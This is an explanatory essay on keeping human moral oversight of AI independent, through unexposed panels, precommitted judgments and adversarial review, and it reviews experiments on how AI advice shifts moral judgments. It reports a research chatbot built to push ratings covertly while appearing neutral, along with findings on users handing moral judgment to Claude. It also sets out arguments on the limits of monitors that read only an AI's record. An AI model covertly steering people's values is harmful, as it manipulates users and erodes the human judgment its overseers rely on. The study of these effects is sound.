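# Keeping human moral judgment independent of AI: unexposed panels, judgments recorded first, mixed advisers and adversarial review

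## Why checking an AI requires moral judgments it did not shape

Human overseers of an AI system approve, reject or correct what it does or recommends. When the system gives moral advice, they have little to check it against except their own moral judgment. If they have taken the system's advice for some time, part of that judgment may have come from the system, and their agreement is then weak evidence that the advice is right. Safeguards range from keeping some people away from AI advice altogether to assigning others to argue against it.

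Suppose a hospital ethics committee has used one AI adviser for two years. The adviser has recommended who should get the last intensive-care bed, when to override a family's wishes and how much to tell a frightened patient. The hospital now asks the committee whether its moral advice is sound. The members review fifty of the adviser's past recommendations and endorse forty-seven.

The adviser may simply be good, or two years of its advice may have brought the members round to its outlook, in which case they would have endorsed about as many recommendations whatever that outlook was. Their approval is evidence of sound advice only to the extent that they are more likely to approve sound advice than unsound advice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee with no history with the adviser would approve 90 percent of sound recommendations and 30 percent of unsound ones. Its approval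 is three times as likely for a sound recommendation, so an approval should raise a person's confidence from 50 to 75 percent. If the hospital's own committee would approve 95 percent of sound recommendations and 85 percent of unsound ones, the ratio is about 1.1, and an approval should raise confidence from 50 to only 53 percent. The three refusals lose less of their value as evidence, because on these figures the committee rejects unsound advice three times as often as sound advice.

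The same hospital may use AI to read scans, and its radiologists may have come to see scans the way the software does. But errors that the two share tend to show up eventually in biopsy results and in whether patients recover or die, which neither the software nor the radiologists control.

Research on oversight relies heavily on this kind of outside answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models for factual accuracy. Each sentence had a reference label from high-quality human raters. The AI was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences, and the majority vote of ordinary raters was right on 80.6 percent. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, at 71.3 percent to the AI's 60.5 percent. Using the human votes for those sentences and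 the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a later test across several kinds of task, found less to gain, because the AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9 percent of items. Identifying even those items required an answer key. Without one, researchers would know only where the people and the AI disagreed. Jain and colleagues give moral reasoning as an example of a field that may have no good way of getting such labels.

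Outcomes test the factual part of a moral judgment. If the adviser predicts that a rule for allocating hospital beds will save more lives, the results can show that the prediction was wrong. But no later event settles whether saving more lives should have outweighed a promise to one patient. Later generations may judge that question, but AI advice can shape their judgment in the same way.

### Exposure, drift and deference

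A judgment is independent if it would have been the same had the AI under review given different advice. Suppose there were a second hospital, identical to the committee's except that its AI adviser had leaned the other way for two years. If the second hospital's committee would now endorse the opposite recommendations, neither committee's approval is independent.

People can be exposed to AI advice directly or second-hand. Direct exposure is a person's own use of AI advice, including the AI summaries in search results, which people often read without intending to consult an AI. Second-hand exposure is AI influence that comes through other people, media or institutions, such as a colleague who repeats a chatbot's argument or a professional guideline whose drafters used a chatbot. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) point to research showing that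 vocabulary typical of language models has entered academic writing and even spoken podcasts. They add that borrowing words is very different from handing over decisions, but it still shows that chatbots can influence people who never use them.

Second-hand exposure makes it hard to say what an uninfluenced human view would be. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno accept that developers can keep training text clean by keeping old data, filtering out machine-written text and commissioning new material from people. But these remedies cannot make the people who write the new material independent again. They also assume an AI-free human baseline, which the two researchers doubt can be taken for granted. Tests of AI morality face a cruder version of this problem. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge a model's moral competence by comparing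 its answers with human ones, and that AI-generated responses now contaminate the online surveys used to collect the human answers.

Drift is any change, for better or worse, that AI advice causes in people's moral judgments. People can learn from AI advice, and an overseer who refused ever to change her mind because of an AI would be a poor one. Drift is a problem when it comes from deference, which means adopting a view because an adviser holds it, without weighing the adviser's reasons.

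Take two members of the hospital committee who used to think that doctors should go along when a family asks them to hide a terminal diagnosis from the patient. The adviser repeatedly recommended against this, and both members now oppose it. One of them learned from a point the adviser raised, that patients who do not know they are dying cannot settle their affairs. She asked the nurses, and it fitted what they had seen. She now applies the point to cases the adviser never handled, and once used it to argue against the adviser, when a patient had said plainly that he did not want to know. The other member also drifted toward the adviser's view, but he was deferring to it because it is usually right.

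If the adviser had recommended the opposite for two years, he would have adopted that view instead. Her case is less clear. A bad argument for the opposite view might not have moved her, but she might still hold her old opinion if the adviser had never raised the point about settling affairs. Her judgment has improved, but it is not fully independent, so she cannot serve as an outside witness on that question when the adviser is tested. Someone can be right without being independent, and a check on an AI needs some people who are independent of it.

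Deference is often reasonable. Most people defer to pharmacists about doses, and they are right to, because pharmacists have a track record. An overseer, however, is supposed to establish whether her adviser is reliable. If she assumes that it is when forming her view, she cannot then use that view to confirm its reliability.

Telling the two apart is harder in practice than in the example. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno draw a similar line between looking for information and what they call AI delegation, where a person brings an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking or comparison with alternatives, or with less thought. They suggest observing whether people adopt a recommendation that conflicts with their earlier view, expert advice or an alternative the researcher deliberately presents. Researchers could also record how long people spend on the options,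 whether they ask for a second opinion and whether they are willing to justify the decision in their own words. These are proposals for experiments, and existing studies mostly cover what people say they do or intend to do with AI, so it is still unknown how common delegation is.

The form of the advice also seems to matter. Jain and colleagues compared ten forms of help for their fact-checkers. When the AI showed only search results and quotations, people did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. When it also showed its explanation, verdict and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. In a later round, with more practised raters, help that included the verdict and confidence made people less accurate than no help at all. These results are consistent with the idea that people learn from the evidence an AI shows them but defer to its conclusions.

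This may not carry over well to ethics. A fact-checker can open the web page the AI found, but an ethics committee that confirms a consideration is true still can't look up how much it should weigh. An adviser could also steer people with true and relevant points by raising only those that support one side. In one moral-decision experiment, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a participant recalled that the AI's reasoning led them to think of a case as if it were murder, which could be an insight or the result of loaded framing.

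### How many judges a group is worth

An adviser's influence is rarely total, because committee members had views before the adviser arrived and have different life experiences. Statisticians measure this partial independence with the effective number of judges, which is how many fully independent judges would provide as much information as a given group of correlated ones.

The derivation is short. Suppose that each of n judges makes errors with the same variance, s², and that r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. An r of 0 means that one judge's mistakes give no hint of another's, and an r of 1 means that they all make the same mistakes. The variance of the group's average is then (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). For m fully independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

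effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 judges and r = 0.05 this is 100 / 5.95, or about 17. For r = 0.30 it is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice in conversation, but it reduces a group of 100 to the equivalent of about 17 independent people. Adding more people can't make up for this loss, because the effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 20 at r = 0.05 and 3.3 at r = 0.30. Ten people who are nearly independent therefore have a higher effective number than a thousand who share an adviser and correlate at 0.30.

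Decades before AI advice, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits the formula for that number to Kish (1965) and applies it to AI systems that grade other AI systems, as do Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Their ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and so were worth about 3.5 independent judges, while three leading models from different developers were worth only about 1.4.

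Applying the formula to moral questions takes some care, because r is a correlation between errors. Hossain and colleagues could compute it because they had trusted labels for each item. Nobody has such labels for moral questions. An observer can see only whether people agree, and people agree for many reasons, including that they are right or that they grew up in the same place. Human judgments were correlated before any AI existed, so the useful quantity to measure is how much correlation AI advice adds. One way to estimate this is to compare agreement among people who use the adviser with agreement among similar people who do not, which is possible only while some of the second group remain.

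The average correlation can also hide how errors are distributed among judges. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation can fall even while majority decisions become less reliable. A committee on which three of nine members rely heavily on the adviser might look more independent by this measure than it is. The effective number measures how much separate information went into the vote, not the probability that the majority is right.

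### Where the concern comes from

Part of the concern comes from an informal debate among researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The debate starts from the idea that many of the faults researchers look for in AI systems probably have counterparts in people. An AI that behaves well in situations like those it met in training can go wrong in unfamiliar ones, and human moral intuition also formed in a narrow range of circumstances. Suppose that a computer game accidentally evolves creatures that seem to be sentient. Intuition offers little guidance on whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, and leaving it running to be safe would tie up a computer that might do more good with other work. People are also open to manipulation by agents cleverer than they are. Adding a human overseer to a safety scheme and assuming that person's judgment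 is sound leaves these problems unaddressed.

One answer in that debate is to rely on idealised humans. In the pure version, these are emulations of human brains that live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, protected from strange situations and manipulators. Nobody can build this, so the practical version has the AI learn from actual people for now while aiming at what the idealised humans would conclude after reflection. The AI could then stop relying on actual people if their values became corrupted. A milder variant has the AI learn from ordinary people who are kept in safe surroundings with their basic needs met.

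If actual people all went wrong in the same direction, they wouldn't contradict each other, so an AI that becomes suspicious only when people disagree would have nothing to alert it. In the formula, this is the case of a high r, where people can easily be near-unanimous even when they are wrong.

Critics asked whether people in a protected setting would know enough to judge. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it, and a panel may likewise be wrong about experiences it has never had. The reply was that idealised humans could seek out any experience they thought would improve their judgment, provided that they chose when, and at least one critic accepted this. The reply works well for imaginary people with unlimited time, but less well for an actual panel that avoids AI advice, because to judge life with AI advisers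 the panel would need, among other things, to experience it.

Jain and colleagues expect that people will have to stay involved in oversight even if AI becomes the better rater on most tasks. One reason they give is that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any machine on questions about human preferences. They add that human values keep changing, so an AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

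A reader of Bridgers, Jain and colleagues' blog post on this work objected that treating people as accurate by definition is convenient on easy problems but breaks down on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and they sometimes disagree with their own answer when asked about it. They may even endorse a non-human procedure, such as an AI's, over their own first response. This would be a paradox if people were accurate by definition. The same reader expected AI to become so good at predicting human behaviour that no plan should rely on AI not knowing what people will say.

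The objection still allows a weaker claim, that people are the source of information about human values, even where that information is hard to obtain. A predictive model does not remove the need for this information, because someone must still compare the predictions with what people actually conclude. Applied to the hospital committee, though, the definitional argument would make whatever people believe after two years of advice correct because they believe it. No drift in their views could then be a mistake, and the adviser could make itself right by persuading them. Human authority over values can serve as a check only if it rests on judgments that people reached in an acceptable way. The problem is hard mostly because people disagree about which ways are acceptable.

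Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the most formal version of this concern in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They argue that to tell whether an AI system still serves the goal that people authorised, an overseer needs "reference information", which is something trusted from outside the system's own record, such as reliable labels or an authorised specification. Their example is a bibliography entry. The authors, title, journal and year can all look complete whether or not the cited work exists, so someone has to search the literature to find out. By a count they cite, about one in 277 biomedical papers early in 2026 referred to a work that does not exist.

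Suppose that two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in one and strayed in the other. A monitor that reads only the record gets the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict, and one of the verdicts is wrong. Adding more monitors of the same record doesn't help, because they get the same input too.

Li and colleagues use "drift" for an AI's departure from its goal, whereas here it means a change in people. They also leave the legitimacy of the human standard outside their framework, for society to judge. But the proof extends to overseers. An overseer whose moral views came entirely from the AI's past advice would be one more monitor reading the same record, and a committee of such overseers would be several more monitors reading it. Real overseers are never wholly like this, and the effective number of judges measures how close a group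 has come to it.

### Four measures and their origins

Four measures aim to keep some of the reference information under human control. An unexposed panel avoids AI advice so that others can compare its judgments with those of people who use such advice. To precommit a judgment, a person writes it down and dates it before seeing the AI's answer. Overseers can also consult AI advisers from different developers, hoping that the systems do not all share the same faults. In adversarial review, people are assigned to argue against the AI's recommendation.

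Of these measures, precommitment has the clearest basis in earlier research. Jain and colleagues cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who found that people rely less blindly on an AI if they must make an initial decision before they see its advice. That study dealt with over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions generally, and a dated archive of moral judgments extends the idea. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno list culturally diverse models and adversarial checking among the things that might keep AI advice from making everyone's decisions alike, but they mention both only in passing and do not design a procedure for either.

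No one seems to have published a proposal for a standing unexposed panel on moral questions, or worked out in print who would sit on it or how long a term should last. The idea circulates as an informal suggestion, and it most closely resembles the protected human of the alignment debate.

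## How much AI advice changes moral judgment

Whether these measures are worth the effort depends on how much AI advice changes people's moral judgments. Several experiments show that it can change them within minutes. In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which side the advice took, so the results are much better evidence of how an adviser with a consistent leaning can influence people than of how ordinary chatbots do.

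### Advice that takes a side

The largest effects come from the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a bridge into its path, killing him. Krügel and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, put the case to 1,269 people in May 2023. Each participant read advice for or against pushing, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. When the advice included an argument, 70 percent of those advised to push approved of pushing, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Leaving out the argument did not weaken the advice's effect, whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to the human adviser.

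Everyone in the experiment received advice, so it is impossible to tell how many people changed their minds, or whether the advice to push influenced people more than the advice against it. The researchers replaced "drives" with "can still influence" in the title of the published version, *Justification optional* (2026).

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports experiments on how advice affects people's answers to everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK considered six such cases, each with four sentences of advice favouring either the selfish or the generous option. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from ChatGPT and others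 that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end of a 100-point scale than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as the more reliable adviser, but advice attributed to him moved their answers no more than advice attributed to ChatGPT.

This result, too, compares two groups that both received advice. In a second experiment, with 490 people, Landes and colleagues recorded each person's answer before and after the advice. They also varied the adviser's track record. Participants first asked a chatbot called AdviceAI their own questions, and it gave some of them useful answers and the rest nonsense. It told one person who asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants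 rated the nonsensical version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same advice about the dilemma. The researchers estimate that selfish advice moved people 17.6 points towards the selfish option whichever version they had used, and that generous advice moved them between 6 and 11 points the other way.

The second experiment used only two dilemmas, chosen because the advice had shifted people's answers to them in the first experiment, so the shift would probably be smaller on the average moral question. Answering beforehand did not protect people from the advice here, but Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, found no effect of random AI feedback on kidney-allocation choices among people who had already made ten such choices.

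The footbridge gaps of 43 and 54 percentage points are not comparable with a shift of 13 or 18 points on a slider. On a yes-or-no question, someone close to undecided can switch answers after only a slight change in their view.

### Deference that is not blind

In the third experiment by Landes and colleagues, 663 people received selfish advice from the useful version of AdviceAI. Some got the same argument with it as in the earlier experiments. Others got a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of an argument, which kept the advice about as long. The rest got absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might resent selling for only $200. The table compares the results with those of the second experiment.

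| Experiment | What people saw with or before the selfish advice | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Second | An adviser that had been useful | 17.6 points towards the selfish option |
| Second | An adviser that had talked nonsense | 17.6 points towards it |
| Third | Good reasons | about 10 points towards it |
| Third | No reasons | 6.9 points towards it |
| Third | Absurd reasons | 6.9 points away from it |

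The figure for good reasons comes from the average that Landes and colleagues report for the good-reasons and no-reasons groups combined, assuming the two groups were the same size. This figure is well below the 17.6 points that the same kind of advice produced in the second experiment, so neither number reliably measures how far advice moves people in general. Comparisons within each experiment are more informative.

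The version of the adviser that recommended potted plants moved people as much as the useful one, which suggests they weren't following it because of its track record. They didn't seem to be weighing its reasons either, since the researchers found no significant difference between the effects of a good argument and none. The quality of the reasons mattered only when they were absurd, and then people moved away from the advice. Landes and colleagues infer that people check each piece of advice for obvious signs that something is wrong and, if they find none, shift towards it because the adviser recommended it. People rated the adviser that gave good reasons as more trustworthy than the one that gave none, but they followed both about equally.

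Such a check would catch sentient laptops, but not an adviser that makes only sensible points and makes them all for one side.

The inference that people deferred to the adviser has two weaknesses. First, the researchers planned for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit from good reasons. Second, the dilemmas were simple. The version without reasons mentioned both prices, and anyone can see that $300 is more than $200. A bare recommendation may have prompted people to think again and supply the argument themselves, which would not be deference in the strict sense. Reasons might matter more in a harder case, where the adviser raises something people would not have thought of.

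*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* offers some evidence that they can. In the experiment, 165 people worked through moral dilemmas in three conditions: alongside a human majority, with an AI that gave brief answers, and with an AI that also explained its answers. The majority and the AIs all gave answers that went against generally accepted moral norms. The researchers report that the AI that explained its answers influenced people about as much as the human majority did. This may be compatible with the results on laptops. An answer that breaks an accepted norm already looks wrong, so people would reject it after a quick check if it came without an explanation, but an explanation could persuade them to accept it. No experiment has tested this directly.

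In the footbridge and laptop experiments, people followed an AI about as readily as a human adviser, so deference to AI may differ little from deference to other people. Deference to AI matters more for oversight, though, because committee members who would each have consulted a different friend may all consult the same AI, which reduces the number of independent judgments.

### Chatbots that nobody has steered

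The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a company that studies how people make decisions, tested conditions closer to ordinary AI use in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). In August 2025, BIT gave five tasks to 3,793 British and American adults. Four tested well-known biases, such as sticking with a bad choice because one has already paid for it. In the fifth, a pair of trolley problems, participants judged whether it is morally acceptable to switch a train onto a side track, killing one person to save five, and whether it is acceptable to push a man off a bridge for the same purpose.

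One group had no chatbot. A second could consult one based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. Nobody told the chatbot which answer to favour. A fourth group had to use a reflective version that was instructed to ask questions and not give answers.

Without a chatbot, approval was about 71 percentage points higher for switching the train than for shoving the man. Neither of the chatbots that gave answers changed this gap significantly, but the reflective one, which asked questions, narrowed it by 14 points. BIT suggests that these questions led people to notice how alike the two cases are and to answer more consistently. The reflective chatbot made no recommendation, so if the effect is real, a chatbot can change moral judgments through its choice of questions alone.

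The result is uncertain because waiting for the chatbot made people give up. Among those who started, 94 percent of the group without a chatbot finished, compared with 65 percent of the group with the reflective one. The people who stayed may have been unusually patient or thoughtful. BIT calculated that, in the worst case, some of its results, including this one, could shrink substantially or even reverse.

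These figures also give a rough baseline for the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues. About 14 percent of the people without a chatbot approved of pushing the man. In the experiment, approval was 23 to 27 percent among people who read advice against pushing and 70 to 77 percent among people who read advice in favour. The samples, wording and years differ, but the comparison suggests that the advice in favour caused most of the difference between the two groups.

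The answering chatbots' lack of effect is only mildly reassuring. An unsteered chatbot may give balanced answers or push different users in opposite directions, and an average would hide its influence in either case. An adviser that a committee has used for two years could consistently lean one way without anyone having intended it.

The best non-experimental evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and at other institutions. They used Claude models to classify about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025, looking for several kinds of "disempowerment", including the distortion of people's value judgments. Because a transcript rarely shows what someone's values were beforehand, they mostly measured the potential for distortion, which arises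 when a user hands moral judgment over to the AI.

Sharma and colleagues use a scale with four levels. At the lowest, the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives. In a mild case, a user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say. In a moderate case, the AI becomes the judge of right and wrong, as when a user asks it whether they are a good person. In a severe case, a user systematically hands over moral judgment and might tell the AI that they trust only its ethical guidance. Anthropic puts severe cases at roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, and mild cases of each kind of disempowerment at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, about 48,000 would be severe.

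Most conversations with Claude involve little need for moral advice. About 40 percent were about software development, and fewer than 1 percent of those showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of any kind. The rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. An ethics committee asks its adviser almost entirely about values, so the rate for all conversations probably understates the risk to its members.

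The scale sensibly separates learning from handing over judgment by how people use the AI, but it misclassifies some cases. The committee member who checked the adviser's good point with the nurses did so outside the chat. If she had opened by asking the adviser who was right, her transcript might have looked just like her colleague's, even though only he deferred. The scale also doesn't record whether anyone's view changed. People may ignore a moral verdict they asked for, or adopt the AI's opinion after a balanced discussion.

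Sharma and colleagues also looked for cases where distortion had actually happened. They found people who had acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and people who regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. They found no actual distortion of value judgments, but they warn against concluding much from that. Their method relied on signs within a single conversation, such as expressions of regret, and a person whose values have shifted gradually may not know there is anything to regret. Users rarely pushed back in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave such exchanges more approval than average. A committee's satisfaction with its adviser is therefore poor evidence that the adviser has not altered its members' judgment.

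### How long a change lasts

Only one of these experiments tested whether changes in moral judgment lasted beyond the same day. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23. Each rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. After rating each act, participants talked for five minutes with a chatbot based on ByteDance's Doubao model. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating, and for the other four it chatted about something neutral, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them gave a third rating about two weeks later.

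The chatbot's instructions were to appear neutral, raise aggravating or mitigating considerations as questions, and never reveal which way it was pushing. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5.

Ratings that the AI tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the conversation and were 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that it tried to raise went from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the conversation and were 4.67 two weeks later, though these figures come from only 26 people. The average rating of acts that participants had not discussed hardly changed. Views on how much punishment people deserved changed less, and less consistently.

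Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be followed by more moderate ones, could explain these shifts without any influence from the chatbot. Someone who gives an act an 8 in a severe mood may well give it a 7 on another day. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, where extreme ratings would tend to drift anyway. Averaging the ratings of undiscussed acts does not control for this drift, because high ratings that fall cancel low ratings that rise. The main measure of persuasion has the same flaw, because it counted movement towards the middle as positive for the discussed acts but counted only rises as positive for the undiscussed ones.

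Teng and colleagues addressed part of this problem in their supplement by splitting the undiscussed acts into those with high and low first ratings. Neither set's ratings changed significantly over the five minutes, while those of the discussed acts did, so the immediate effect looks real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings of undiscussed acts fell significantly, while those of the discussed acts stayed about where the chatbot had left them. The researchers take this as proof that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the difference between the discussed and undiscussed acts was shrinking.

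Comparing first ratings with two-week ratings, using the same split, would show how much of the chatbot's effect remained, but no such comparison is reported. If high ratings of undiscussed acts fell by a hypothetical 0.5 points over the whole period, for example, the chatbot could account for only about 0.2 of the 0.7-point fall for discussed acts. The two-week effect may well exist, but its size is unknown.

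The claim that the effect grew stronger has even less support. Ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the conversation. The claim rests on standardised effect sizes, which divide a shift by the spread of the ratings. The largest is 2.069 in the abstract but 2.269 in the text. A common formula, applied to the means and spreads that Teng and colleagues report for the acts the chatbot made people judge more strictly, gives an effect size of about 0.95 both straight after the conversation and two weeks later.

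The experiment also leaves other explanations open. Participants talked about pets in the control conversations, so five minutes of thinking hard about an act might have changed their ratings even without AI. The researchers had also picked acts that people judged moderately wrong and without much confidence, which left plenty of room for ratings to move, and firmer convictions might barely shift.

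Teng and colleagues conclude that participants did not notice the persuasion. They infer this from participants finding the persuading and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But they did not ask participants directly, and someone can like a chatbot while knowing that it is arguing for a side.

An earlier experiment on ChatGPT and moral dilemmas provides better evidence of unnoticed influence. According to *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*, a summary on the science-news site Scimex, 80 percent of participants denied that the statements they had read had influenced their answers. But the answers they thought they would have given without those statements still leaned towards what the statements had recommended. People who try to set aside an AI's advice may therefore still be influenced by it.

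The evidence on effects lasting longer than two weeks concerns beliefs about facts. Landes and colleagues describe an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short exchanges with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average. Two months later, the reduction had not changed significantly. Someone who has learned why a conspiracy theory fails can still know it two months later. They can remember a moral consideration for just as long, but may return to giving it the weight they gave it before.

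Teng and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which people's conformity to others' opinions wore off within about three days. They suggest that AI persuasion lasts longer because chatbots can tailor their arguments so well, and they point to work in which GPT-4 out-persuaded human debaters on political issues. But people can conform to an opinion simply because others hold it, while participants in Teng and colleagues' own study spent five minutes on arguments about the case. The effect may have lasted longer because participants engaged with arguments, rather than because the arguments came from an AI.

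People might keep a view for months if reasons persuaded them to adopt it, but only for days if they adopted it by deferring. No one seems to have tested this on moral judgments. Landes and colleagues, whose experiments come closest to isolating deference, did not follow up with their participants.

BIT did test whether the chatbot's effect lasted after it was taken away. At the end of the survey, all the groups faced two new problems without help, one about gym memberships and one about whether to see a film with terrible reviews after paying for the ticket. The groups did not differ significantly. Earlier in the survey, the compulsory answering chatbot had weakened people's tendency to stick with a meeting room because they had already paid for it. Having paid more raised the share who stuck with the room by 16 percentage points, against 29 in the group without a chatbot. People apparently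 followed the chatbot's advice without learning the principle well enough to apply it to a cinema ticket. BIT ran no such test for the trolley problem, so this is only a hint that advice on one question may not influence people's answers to others.

There is little reason to think that people who have used AI can serve as independent judges after a break from it. A break stops new advice from reaching them directly, but the effects of earlier advice may remain. Two weeks may not be enough for those effects to fade from moral judgments, and two months was not enough for conspiracy beliefs, though both results followed only short conversations. No study has measured whether people's moral views revert after they lose access to an AI adviser they had relied on for years.

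If deference does wear off within days, which is the more hopeful possibility, the committee member who deferred to the adviser about hiding diagnoses might return to his old opinion after a short break. His colleague, who learned from the adviser's point, would keep her new opinion, and nobody should want her to forget what she learned. Even a long break would not make her judgment on that question independent of the adviser.

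## Panels of people kept away from AI advice

Changes that AI advice makes to people's views may persist after the advice stops, so overseers need to be compared with people who have had as little AI advice as possible. Organisers can form an unexposed panel by recruiting people who do not use AI, paying users to stop, or isolating a group for the length of a task. The three designs differ greatly in cost and in the AI influences they leave in place.

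### Non-users, paid abstainers and isolated groups

People who don't use generative AI are the easiest to enlist, at least while there are still plenty of them. Organisers need only survey them, and chatbots have never advised them directly. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56 percent of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, which leaves 44 percent who did not.

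But people choose whether to use AI, and those who don't may differ in other ways from those who do. According to research cited in *Opting Out of Generative AI* (2025), older people, women and people with less education or lower socio-economic status tend to be less accepting of new technology. Some people also avoid AI because they think using it is wrong. A panel of non-users may therefore hold unusual moral views for reasons unrelated to their lack of AI advice. Non-users can also be exposed to that advice second-hand, for example through a relative who consults a chatbot.

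Organisers who pay users to stop using AI can choose at random who stops and who carries on. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 American ChatGPT users, randomly assigning 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for a single day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from other devices. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference probably comes from the abstinence.

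Abstaining didn't remove whatever the abstainers had already learned from AI. It also led them to meet more people in person than the control group did and to feel slightly less lonely. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an AI. A colleague's answer may come from ChatGPT, so an abstainer may still be exposed to AI advice second-hand. Spending more time with other people might also change someone's moral views, and a comparison of abstainers with users can't separate that effect from the effect of going without AI advice.

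Courts have long experience of isolating jurors. When George Zimmerman stood trial in Florida for killing Trayvon Martin, deputies kept the six jurors in a hotel for 22 nights. According to the Los Angeles Times' *For 22 days, Zimmerman jurors lived in a law enforcement bubble* (2013), deputies monitored the jurors' phone calls, mail, reading, television and internet use, and visitors signed an agreement not to discuss the case. One juror later said she had "no clue whatsoever" how big the case had become.

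Supervising people as in an exam is a milder form of isolation. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers barred some students from using AI tools, and two proctors in each computer lab watched them and noted violations on a seating chart. The students' computers had Google, Wikipedia and a college library's website already open. A panel judging moral questions and supervised this way would also need a search engine without AI summaries.

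Isolating a panel can keep out both direct and second-hand AI advice, but only for days or weeks, and it doesn't affect the views members already hold. Isolation works for juries because most of what could bias them is coverage of one recent case. But people have been hearing about honesty and mercy all their lives, and in the past few years some of what they heard came from AI. An isolated panel is therefore most useful on new questions, where little AI advice can have reached anyone before the panel was isolated.

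*A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the experiment in which AI and human majorities pushed people towards answers that broke moral norms, used a simple version of this design. Its reference point was the answers of a control group that faced the same dilemmas with no AI and no social pressure. Such a group shows what people say when no AI is advising them at that moment, but not what they would think if AI had never advised them.

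### Calculating drift

Suppose a chain of hospitals is about to give its ethics committees an AI adviser. Organisers choose moral questions the adviser will deal with, such as whether doctors may override a family's wishes in a certain kind of case. The future overseers and the panel both answer them before the adviser arrives. The overseers then work with the adviser for a year while the panel avoids AI, and both groups answer again. The estimated drift is the overseers' change minus the panel's change.

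| Group | Approve at the start | Approve a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Panel | 40% | 46% | 6 points |
| Estimated drift | | | 9 points |

The panel's 6 points represent whatever would have changed the overseers' answers anyway, such as a scandal in the news or having answered the questions before. Without a panel, the hospitals would have attributed all 15 points to the adviser. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences, and Zhao and colleagues used a version of it to estimate the effect of abstinence on loneliness.

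The estimate assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the adviser. They can start at different levels. If the panel had gone from 30 to 36 percent, the estimate would still be 9 points. Random assignment makes equal change likely, but with a panel of non-users it is only an assumption. If the panel is older than the overseers, and the scandal affects younger people's views more, the calculation will count the difference as drift. Organisers can test the assumption by questioning both groups several times before the adviser is introduced, to see whether their answers rise and fall together.

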